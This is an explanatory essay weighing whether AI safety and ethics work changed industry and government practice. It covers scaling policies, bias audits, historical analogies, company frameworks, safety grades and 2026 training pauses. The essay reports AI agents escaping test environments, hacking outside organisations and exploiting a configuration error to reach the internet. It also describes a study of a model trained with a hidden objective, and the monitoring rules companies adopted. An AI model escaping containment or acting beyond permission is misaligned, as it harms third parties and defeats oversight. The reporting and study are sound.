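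At the Bletchley summit, Anthropic's chief executive said that the Alignment Research Center had first suggested such policies (Amodei 2023, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit*). He also said that he had devised the safety levels himself, written several drafts from scratch and spent 10–20% of his time on the policy for three months. The company therefore did much of the design work, even though the basic idea came from elsewhere.

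The example is valuable because companies rarely acknowledge outside influence this plainly. There are two complications, one of which is who came first. A forum discussion, *Has Anthropic already made the externally legible* (2024), quotes an Anthropic announcement from 8 March 2023, twelve days before the date given for Barnes's talk. The company was already planning to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, so the idea may have been circulating among all of them.

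These outsiders were also close to the company. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president. Another online discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, lists Christiano among the first trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the panel to which Anthropic's board ultimately answers. The case therefore shows that the movement could get an idea adopted by a company that its own members had helped to found and fund. It is weaker evidence that an institute could persuade a company with no such ties.

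The idea also reached governments quickly. When ARC Evals published its account, a California state senator and Britain's technology secretary had already discussed responsible scaling in public. In its submission on the subject, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomed the British government's support for the approach. Karnofsky now thinks that requirements to have such a policy make up a substantial part of the most promising AI regulation that has passed or come close to passing. But he says no law has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or a pause in particular circumstances. In his experience, politicians find it much easier to require what companies already do. If he is right, voluntary policies can help produce laws, but the laws won't ask for much more than the companies have already accepted. (Whether companies kept to their policies is a separate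 matter.)

### Interpretability and the expert panel

Defenders also credit the field with much of interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. Chris Olah, whom the Vox journalist met at the 2015 conference, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and did much to found that area of research. He later co-founded Anthropic.

In one experiment raised in the forum debate, researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and it failed. The sceptic was unimpressed, since the researchers had planted the flaw themselves and searching the training data could reveal it. But the result supports Apollo's argument that outside testers need to see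 inside a model.

Governments at the Bletchley summit agreed to commission the International AI Safety Report, and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, became its chair. The first full edition came out in January 2025, with contributions from 96 experts and an advisory panel that 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD nominated. It summarises the evidence on what advanced AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks, but doesn't recommend policies.

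Climate science has had a similar panel since 1988, so the format wasn't new. But the report gave governments a common description of the risks, including dangers that most officials had probably never considered a few years earlier. This is evidence that the work influenced vocabulary, and perhaps norms, though a government can help produce the report and then not act on it.

### Model cards and bias audits

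At least one of the AI ethics stream's inventions has better evidence behind it than anything in the safety stream.

In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short document describing what a model is for, how its developers tested it and how well it works for different groups of people. Gebru and others had already proposed similar "datasheets" for training data. Model cards became common across the industry. They came from the ethics stream, but the safety stream's best-known policy, Anthropic's first safety framework, also lists them among its commitments for level 2 models.

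The original proposal asked developers to report results separately for groups such as women and men, or people with darker and lighter skin. Anthropic's commitment mentions capabilities, limitations, evaluations and intended uses, but not differences in results between groups. The idea came from researchers inside a technology company, so it isn't a simple case of outsiders changing an industry.

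Bias audits give a clearer test. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, then at the MIT Media Lab, and Gebru published an audit of three commercial systems that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The systems were wrong about at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but IBM's was wrong about 34.7% of darker-skinned women. When Deborah Raji and Buolamwini later retested the systems, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 17%, Face++'s to about 4% and Microsoft's to under 2%. They also tested systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, and found error rates for darker-skinned women of about 31% and 22%.

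This comparison makes it likely that public criticism prompted at least some of the improvement. It isn't conclusive, because nobody had measured Amazon and Kairos the same way before, and they may have been improving too. Greater accuracy also doesn't satisfy campaigners who want a ban.

Ethics researchers also got an audit requirement into law. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools, and to publish a summary. But researchers from Cornell, Consumer Reports and Data & Society checked 391 employers and found published audits for only 18. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their software.

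### The people it trained

The defenders in the forum debate base much of their case on the need for people who can use these methods. They credit effective altruism with more and better-staffed government AI institutes, independent testers and training programmes. Many of the people involved accepted lower pay or less prestigious jobs, at least at first.

Individual careers support this case. Buck Shlegeris was a software engineer at PayPal in 2015 and later helped found Redwood Research. Christiano became head of AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Jade Leung and Geoffrey Irving took senior posts at its British counterpart. In AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes said METR's mission was to "have the world not be taken by surprise by dangerous AI stuff", and few people outside the field were training for that job.

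Staffing is probably the hardest of these mechanisms to dismiss, because a new government institute can't test models without people who know how. But critics can cite the same careers as evidence. Karnofsky went from running the field's main funder to designing Anthropic's safety policy, according to the Berkman Klein Center's short profile, *Holden Karnofsky*. Defenders can see this as an expert taking his ideas where they matter most, while critics can see a funder joining a company that his movement was supposed to be watching.

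### Would it have happened anyway?

The forum sceptic mainly objected that companies and governments would have done most of this without the movement. He argued that any company that wants a reliable product has a reason to study how its models go wrong. Customers don't like a system nobody can explain, so companies would have paid for interpretability. He thought the Australian government might also have set up an AI safety institute anyway, since its statements emphasised fake pornography and threats to jobs more than extinction. He admitted that he knew little about the field.

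One defender conceded that some of the achievements would have happened eventually, but thought it was better that they happened sooner. Another reader complained that the defender's list didn't answer the sceptic, who doubted whether steps towards safer AI, such as institutes, testers and training programmes, led anywhere. The defender replied that AI hadn't yet been capable of causing a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one.

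The argument from commercial incentives works well for inventions that make a product more dependable, but less well for testing whether a model can copy itself to another server, because few customers would ask for that. A company might eventually have run such tests for fear of lawsuits or regulation, but somebody would still have had to design them, and in 2023 ARC Evals was one of the few groups trying. If AI improves as quickly as the field expects, starting this work even a year earlier could matter.

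### What insiders think they got wrong

Some members of the AI safety movement are less complimentary about it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) draws on interviews with 17 AI safety experts. A companion article, *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made*, reports their answers to a question about the movement's big mistakes, past or present.

| Complaint | Experts who raised it |
|---|---|
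| Too much reliance on theoretical arguments about risk | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind probably shouldn't exist | 5 |
| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Underestimated the public and government | 3 |

The numbers are minimums because the interviews were loosely structured, and an expert who didn't mention a problem may still have agreed that it existed. The sample wasn't representative, and readers of another companion article, *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture*, questioned how independent the 17 experts were of Open Philanthropy. The question invited criticism, and McLean came away fairly optimistic about the movement.

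Four experts complained that certain voices in the movement were too extreme or weird, while David Krueger complained that people were too afraid to say bluntly that AI might take over. Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's early theoretical work, saying researchers then had no capable general-purpose models to experiment on. One reader replied that they could have studied Go-playing programs from about 2017.

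The last complaint in the table weakens the defence most. For years many people in the movement considered policy a dead end and hoped companies would adopt technical solutions instead. This helps explain why so much of the drafting happened after ChatGPT's release. If the field had taken government seriously, it could have had proposals ready by then. The reliance on theory weakens the claim about invention, because the methods that spread furthest came mostly from testing real models. The movement probably also lost allies by being insular. Two of the experts thought it had dismissed AI ethics concerns too quickly, even though the two groups want many of the same policies.

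The five who regretted that the three companies existed didn't doubt the movement's influence, but they thought some of its largest effects were bad.

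## How to tell influence from coincidence

All of these positions rest on claims about what would have happened since 2014 without the work, which nobody can observe. For example, people who call the work futile think firms would have built much the same systems, while its defenders think firms would have tested their models less.

The organisations themselves often can't tell whether their work had an effect. GPPi's *How think tanks measure their effectiveness and impact* (2023) reports that none of the think tank representatives consulted claimed to have a measuring system they found useful across the board. According to an article on the website On Think Tanks, people who claim influence for a think tank rarely ask what would have happened without its study.

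### A formula for influence

The influence of a piece of work is the difference between two probabilities:

influence = (probability of the outcome with the work) − (probability of the outcome without it)

Campos and Schiff illustrate this with a researcher, Alice, who receives a grant. If ten other teams are already pursuing the same line of research, her grant may have achieved little, because one of them might have found her results anyway.

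Suppose, to use invented numbers, that after several years of research and advice a country has a 70% chance of setting up an institute to test AI models. If the chance would have been 60% without that work, the work's influence is 10 percentage points; if it would have been 20%, the influence is 50 points. Someone who knows only that the institute opened can't tell which case is true.

Now imagine 100 countries in this position, 70 of which get an institute. If 60 would have got one anyway, only 10 of the 70 institutes exist because of the work, so somebody who credits the work with any particular institute has a one in seven chance of being right. If only 20 countries would have got one anyway, the chance is five in seven. (This assumes that the work never prevented an institute from opening.)

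The same work may also do harm. Suppose having an institute lowers a country's risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point. Suppose the work also adds a 5% chance that dangerous capabilities arrive early, which would raise the risk by 4 points. The expected harm is 5% of 4 points, or 0.2 points.

| | 60% chance without the work | 20% chance without the work |
|---|---|---|
| Influence on the institute | 10 points | 50 points |
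| Expected fall in risk from the institute | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Expected rise in risk from faster AI | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Total effect on risk | 0.1 points worse | 0.3 points better |

With these numbers, the work does more good than harm only if the chance that an institute would have existed without it was below 50%. The answer also depends heavily on the 5%, since the work would be worthwhile in both columns if that figure were 1% and in neither if it were 15%. Nobody knows such probabilities precisely, so well-informed people can disagree about whether a project helped. Campos and Schiff mention that Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation at the centre of the AI safety stream, closed one of its main programmes partly for this reason.

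There is a similar dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. The grant's defenders say that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant hardly sped up AI, and that it may have given the funder more say over safety. These claims are in tension, because if OpenAI could easily have replaced the money, it had less reason to give the funder a say in return.

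The outcome in the formula also needs a date. If a country would have opened its institute two years later without the work, the work had no influence on whether the country ever has one, but it could have had a large influence on whether the country has one this year.

### From proposal to decision

Nobody can observe how likely a firm would have been to make the same decision without outside influence, so researchers look for evidence of how the decision came about. In process tracing, they follow documents, people and dates from a proposal to a decision, and ask at each step what they would expect to find if a particular explanation were true.

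*Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests, which differ in how much finding a piece of evidence proves and how much not finding it proves. In the invented example below, a company adopts a safety policy and an institute says it was the source of that policy.

| Test | Evidence | If it turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The company acted a few months after the institute's report | The claim is worth pursuing | The claim is slightly weaker |
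| Hoop | Somebody at the company knew of the proposal before the decision | The claim survives | The claim is false |
| Smoking gun | Minutes in which executives give the proposal as their reason | The claim is very probably true | The claim is somewhat weaker |
| Doubly decisive | A complete record of the decision, with the proposal as the only reason | The claim is true and its rivals are false | The claim is false |

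The timing of the White House commitment on self-replication is weak evidence (a "straw in the wind") that Barnes's team influenced it. Anthropic's public acknowledgement of ARC Evals is stronger evidence, close to a "smoking gun", at least for where the idea came from. "Doubly decisive" evidence, which supports one explanation and rules out the others, is rarely available, according to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods.

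Hoop tests can mislead when people talk before they publish, as Anthropic's staff and Barnes's team may have done.

Company minutes are also usually private. Even perfect minutes would explain a company's decision without showing what it would have done otherwise. Executives who copied an institute's policy might have written a similar one themselves a month later. In a note added in 2019, Collier stresses that rival explanations can be true together. A company might adopt a test both because an institute designed it and because a large customer demanded it.

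### Comparing companies and ruling out other causes

Another method is to compare firms or countries that had a lot of contact with the work to those that had little. Ideally, researchers would measure both groups before and after. Raji and Buolamwini's retest of face-analysis systems came fairly close, but it lacked earlier results for two of the companies.

A simple comparison of companies could be misleading, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions, using material the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with safety, and companies that had signed the commitments earlier also tended to score higher.

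We can't conclude from the scores that belonging to such a body makes a company more careful. The members include some of the world's largest technology companies, which have more staff to write reports and more journalists watching them. Some of the other companies hardly develop models, so a promise to protect unreleased ones barely applies to them. Apple, which scored lowest at 13%, signed only in July 2024 and so had about five months to publish anything. The scores also measure disclosure, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. There are no comparable scores from before the commitments. Wang and colleagues want companies to report what they did to meet each promise, so that outsiders can tell whether the companies changed anything.

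Firms also copy one another. If an institute persuades one company to publish a safety framework and its rivals follow, comparing the companies will show no difference, even though the institute influenced them all. Comparisons between countries have the same problem, and there are fewer countries to compare.

Researchers then have to consider other causes, which should each leave different traces. If an accident led a company to add a safeguard, the safeguard should come soon after the accident and deal with that kind of failure. If the company feared lawsuits, the record should show that its lawyers were involved. Pressure from customers should show up in contracts and in the products those customers buy. If competition was the cause, companies should match their rivals' safeguards whether or not an institute has recommended them.

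### The Asilomar conference

In February 1975, scientists met at Asilomar in California to agree on safety rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. People often cite the meeting as proof that experts can foresee a danger and prevent it. Grace (2015) examined this claim in *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study published by MIRI.

In 1972 Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium, and planned to put the result into living bacteria. Another scientist, Bob Pollack, told Berg he was worried, and Berg eventually put the experiment on hold. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments, and everybody seems to have observed it. The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium and recommended safety precautions. The US National Institutes of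 Health, which funded most of the research, then made the resulting guidelines a condition of its grants.

The moratorium is good evidence of influence, because the scientists had a strong reason to continue and nobody could have forced them to stop. The causes of the later guidelines are less clear. On the last night of the conference, a law professor explained that scientists might be sued if their research hurt somebody. This frightened the audience and encouraged them to agree on recommendations the next day. Many also hoped that regulating themselves would keep legislators from doing it. Both fears probably helped the experts succeed.

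The conference made laboratories safer in general, since many newcomers to the field had never learned to handle microbes properly. But the dangers that prompted it turned out to be almost non-existent, so it isn't evidence that experts averted a disaster.

Grace also asks what the precautions would have achieved if the danger had been real. Suppose dangerous organisms escaped about once a month and the rules halved that rate. If the organisms caused stomach aches, the rules would halve the problem, but if a single escape could destroy civilisation, the rules would only delay that by about a month. The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards that make a disaster less likely each year but don't rule it out.

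Asilomar is an encouraging precedent for AI only up to a point. In 1975 recombinant DNA research was a small field, one public funder dominated it, and many of its most respected scientists led the effort. They were also dealing with experiments they could already do, not systems that might exist in fifteen years. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make such an agreement harder today. But Grace found that companies followed the guidelines more rigorously than most universities, though they didn't have to. They had strong incentives to comply and more money to spend on safety.

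Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* finds only six cases of self-governance that seem somewhat similar to AI. Self-governance was more likely where the field was small, the risks were obvious, respected scientists supported it and the government looked ready to step in. Some very eminent scientists now support self-governance in AI, but the field is no longer small.

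### Leó Szilárd and the atomic bomb

The physicist Leó Szilárd foresaw nuclear weapons years before anyone built one, and he tried repeatedly to control what happened next. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises a second case study by Grace and cautions that nobody had independently checked the study's conclusions.

Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to interest the military, but the patent achieved neither. He then persuaded other physicists not to publish sensitive results, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to hold back a paper. Its publication led several countries to start weapons programmes. The secrecy probably slowed Germany's project, but it fell far behind the American one for unrelated reasons. Szilárd therefore had a large influence on what physicists published, but perhaps very little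 on who got the bomb first.

In 1939 Szilárd and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in a letter that nuclear weapons were possible, and he set up a committee on uranium in response. Grace concludes that the committee doesn't seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme, so the letter is weaker evidence than it may appear that warnings speed up dangerous technology.

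By 1945 Szilárd wanted the government to consider the long-term consequences of using the bomb. Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again, asking him to see Szilárd, but Roosevelt died in April, according to CERN Courier. The Franck Report set out other scientists' concerns about bombing a Japanese city and about international control, but the United States bombed two cities that August.

Samo Burja and Zachary Lerangis conclude from this history that people can reliably affect a decision only if they make it themselves. Langosco (2022) reviews their report in *Linkpost* and isn't fully convinced, but agrees that anyone who wants influence needs to understand the institutions involved.

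The public may have done more than experts to bring about the restraint that followed the bombings. Collier discusses a study by the political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who argues that horror at the bombings grew into a taboo that helped keep American leaders from using nuclear weapons in later crises. Such restraint can also weaken, and Zia Mian, of Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, describes a more recent turn back towards nuclear weapons and plans to fight with them.

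The atomic bomb differs from AI in a way that matters for persuasion. Nielsen (2024) points out in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* that Szilárd and Einstein could tell Roosevelt which materials would undergo fission and how this would cause an explosion, while people who fear superintelligence can't describe the danger in such detail. Nielsen adds that a sufficiently strong warning would probably lead people to prevent the disaster, and sceptics could then say there had never been any danger. Ord (2022), who also studied the bomb's development, recommends reading that history as "a detailed account of another traveller’s journey in a nearby land", not as a map.

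### Climate research and fossil fuels

Climate scientists have had far more evidence and public support than AI researchers, yet good evidence hasn't been enough to get binding limits through the US Congress. Teles and Schmitt (2011), in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, describe the campaign of more than a decade for cap and trade, a system that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. Environmental groups united behind one proposal, many large businesses supported it, and a former vice president made an Oscar-winning film about climate change, but the bill never reached the Senate floor.

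In 2010 Congress did pass health care reform, after a campaign that was similar in many ways. Teles and Schmitt think the difference in outcome may have been mostly luck. If so, we can't judge campaigners' methods well from either result, or from the success or failure of any one campaign about AI. Teles and Schmitt suggest that donors instead judge a whole collection of grants over many years.

AI campaigners have one advantage over climate campaigners, which is that an AI company can often make a model safer and still sell it, whereas an oil company can't do much about the emissions from its fuel without selling less. But AI testers usually need a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model, while climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company. Campos and Schiff also note that environmentalists can measure their progress in tonnes of carbon dioxide.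 The AI safety stream has no equivalent measure for the risk of extinction.

### Three questions that divide the positions

One test is whether the changes in firms lasted. Teles and Schmitt borrow the term "policy durability" for a reform's survival. American airline deregulation survived despite strong early opposition, but the 1986 tax reform was gradually undone. If companies abandon their safety policies as soon as these become expensive, the people who call the work futile were mostly right. Policies that survive close competition with a rival would be much better evidence for the work's defenders.

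It's also unclear whether governments acted because of this work. ChatGPT would have worried politicians anyway, so it may be most useful to compare the institutions and laws they chose with the ones they would have chosen without the field's proposals and staff. If an official received three proposals and copied one, that would be good evidence of influence, even if the government had already decided to act.

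Finally, the formula compares the work with doing nothing, but donors and researchers could have done something else that might have achieved more. Suppose that, in the invented example, a public campaign for the same price would have given the country an 80% chance of an institute. The research would still have raised the chance to 70%, from either 60% or 20%, but the donors would have done better to pay for the campaign.

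## What changed inside the companies, and what lasted

In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework. Two months later OpenAI's directors tested a much stronger safeguard, their power to dismiss the chief executive.

### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

Since 2019 a nonprofit had controlled the OpenAI company that raised money from investors and sold products. The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to its mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and they could overrule the investors. They didn't need to persuade anybody, so they were in a far better position than any institute or ethics team.

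On 17 November 2023 four of the six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner worked at a Georgetown University think tank. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale that valued the company at $86 billion. Altman returned within five days. Toner and McCauley left the board, and so did Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to remove Altman and then changed his mind.

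The directors' legal power meant little once the investors and staff could rebuild the company somewhere else. But this wasn't a clean test of safety against profit, because the directors never said they had acted over safety. Toner later said that Altman had misinformed the board about the company's safety processes, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the affair for OpenAI blamed a breakdown of trust, not worries about product safety. The directors also gave the staff almost no explanation, and might have kept more of them by arguing their case better.

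OpenAI then lost many of the people who might have made such a case from inside. In July 2023 it had set up a team led by Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and joined Anthropic.

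In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring in which the nonprofit would have given up control. Former employees and charities campaigned against the plan. After talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it completed a revised deal in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about a quarter of the shares and kept the right to appoint the company's directors. The revised deal removed the limits on investors' profits. The board's formal power survived, probably because state officials had a say, but the events of 2023 are a reason to doubt that directors could use it against the wishes of most of the staff.

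### Twelve safety frameworks

Written policies spread more easily than powerful boards. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the Centre for the Governance of AI, 11 other companies had published frameworks similar to Anthropic's by March 2026. An idea that a few people were working out in early 2023 had by then become normal practice among frontier developers.

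Not every company published a framework, though. The Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was one of 16 companies that promised to publish one at a government summit in Seoul in May 2024. Two years later it still had none, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular report card on AI companies.

Apart from what new laws require, a framework binds a company only as long as the company wants it to. The company writes the framework, judges whether it has complied, and can revise it. The experts who graded the companies for the Future of Life Institute found that many frameworks were also vague about who decides. OpenAI's leaders could override its internal safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear which internal body could stop a release without the executives' agreement. xAI had no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to the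 decision to release a model.

Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea, expected early frameworks to be rough. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), he compared them to the first version of a software product, which a company releases early and then improves. He thought critics should worry less about rigour and more about whether companies kept revising their policies and answering the questions they had left open. Anthropic does well on revision, with nine versions listed in its changelog up to July 2026, but the count doesn't show whether the policy became stricter or looser.

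### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, loosened the policy's most important promise, that the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. It replaced this promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do but says it can't promise to do alone. For example, security strong enough to stop a hostile government from stealing a model moved from the company's commitments to its recommendations for the industry.

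Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped to add safeguards and the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. The company also mentioned the lack of effective regulation, in a statement reported in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Dafoe's account of competition is similar, but here a company founded by people worried about AI was applying it to itself.

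Williams and Freund explain another of the company's reasons. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause. That gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models hadn't crossed it.

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some now considered all such company commitments worthless, and that he expected Anthropic to do nothing for safety that would seriously interfere with its business. Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, had expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published on the day of the change, he wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't make similar commitments. He conceded that it had been easy to get the impression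 that the policy was a binding promise.

The history of this warning partly supports both sides. Williams and Freund found that the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, allowed this whenever a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. So the promise was always conditional, but it had become much weaker before Anthropic dropped it.

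Williams and Freund at first disliked the change but came to see it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic would probably never have paused alone, so an honest policy was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. But breaking the promise would have embarrassed the company and might have led regulators to step in, whereas they expect Anthropic to face much less trouble if it reports that the risk is high. They also pointed out that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should have lobbied harder for it.

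Anthropic kept the safeguards it had built under the old policy, including controls against theft and filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky has stressed how much effort these took. They are good evidence that a framework from outside the company changed its practice. Anthropic also began to publish regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, although it mostly decides for itself what to leave out. But it dropped its promise to pause without ever having had to keep it. By its own account, the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while careless rivals carry on, hadn't yet arisen.

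Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute was reporting that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own. OpenAI wasn't following Anthropic, since it had already added an exception in April 2025 that applied if rivals were careless.

### Grading the companies

The institute publishes its index to pressure firms with these comparisons. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from published material and a survey it sent them. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers graded each company from A to F in each area and explained their grades in writing. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give the indicators. The institute averaged the grades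 and kept the individual ones confidential.

The table combines the July 2026 figures with those from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and a forum post, *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which relays the first results. The numbers in brackets are grades on the US university scale, where a C is 2 and a B is 3.

| Company | 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
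|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ or lower | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ or lower | C- (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D+ or lower | F (0.62) | D | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D- | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D+ or lower | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
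| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Whether the companies are improving depends on where the comparison starts. Six of the seven companies graded in July 2025 scored higher a year later, though Anthropic's score rose by only 0.02. xAI's score roughly halved. Of the eight graded in December 2025, only Meta had a better grade by July 2026, and four had a worse one. The institute has changed the indicators between editions, so small differences in score probably mean nothing.

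Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions". His evidence was that five of the nine companies had completed it, after little or no interest at first. That suggests somebody at those companies thought it worth answering, but not that any of them tested a model more carefully as a result. Tegmark named no safeguard that a company had added because of its grade. Approaching American and European legal deadlines also gave companies another reason to improve their frameworks in 2026.

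The people behind the index have strong views on its subject. The institute organised the 2023 pause letter, and the reviewers include Stuart Russell, who signed it, and David Krueger, who has complained that people are too afraid to warn about AI taking over. Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, runs the campaign group Encode, and The Stanford Review, a student newspaper, lists the institute among Encode's funders. Reviewers who fear a catastrophe may grade every company harshly, which would cast more doubt on the claim that the whole industry is failing than on the ranking of the companies. Still, a company with a bad grade can easily blame the graders. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalises companies that let customers download and modify their models.

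### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down in the summer of 2026. Until then, the record had fit the view that outside work is futile, because companies had adopted the field's vocabulary and some of its safeguards but weakened the promises most likely to slow them down.

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI immediately stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored some of this work fairly quickly and checked the rest case by case. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also announced a pause in training, citing the incident and early evidence that the company's coming model, Astra, might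 have reached the most dangerous level for hacking in OpenAI's safety framework.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks |
| Anthropic, August | Some reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

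OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer than the two weeks and restarted it on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. The new safeguards included monitoring that, by OpenAI's estimate, used about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitored. If a monitor raised a serious alarm and staff couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes, they were supposed to pause the work.

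After reviewing 141,000 test runs, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). By early September it had, like OpenAI, paused some training. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) linked the pause to agents acting on the internet without permission.

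On 26 August, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page report on the Hugging Face incident, the first independent investigation of it. Both are small nonprofits that grew out of the safety stream, and they were examining what had gone wrong inside a frontier developer rather than commenting on a finished product. METR later began to investigate Anthropic's incidents as well.

On 12 September Dario Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also feared that a more capable group of agents, as badly behaved as the ones in the OpenAI incident, could do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

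1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress, with governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic's CEO proposed a three-step plan, and the company committed to the first step alone. Altman agreed the same day that OpenAI would take that step too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

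In September OpenAI had to stop again, pausing training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. They found several ways out, which OpenAI says it repaired. It resumed training on 1 October, as The Tribune reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI also halted the rollout of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

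The longest delay came last, and Amodei says no incident caused it. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models to safety, security and related work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller experiments continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

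These delays were real setbacks that the strong version of the futility argument didn't predict, but they were short. Signatories of the 2023 letter had asked every laboratory to stop for six months. The longest of these delays was at a single company, which announced it as six weeks or more, and research continued during it.

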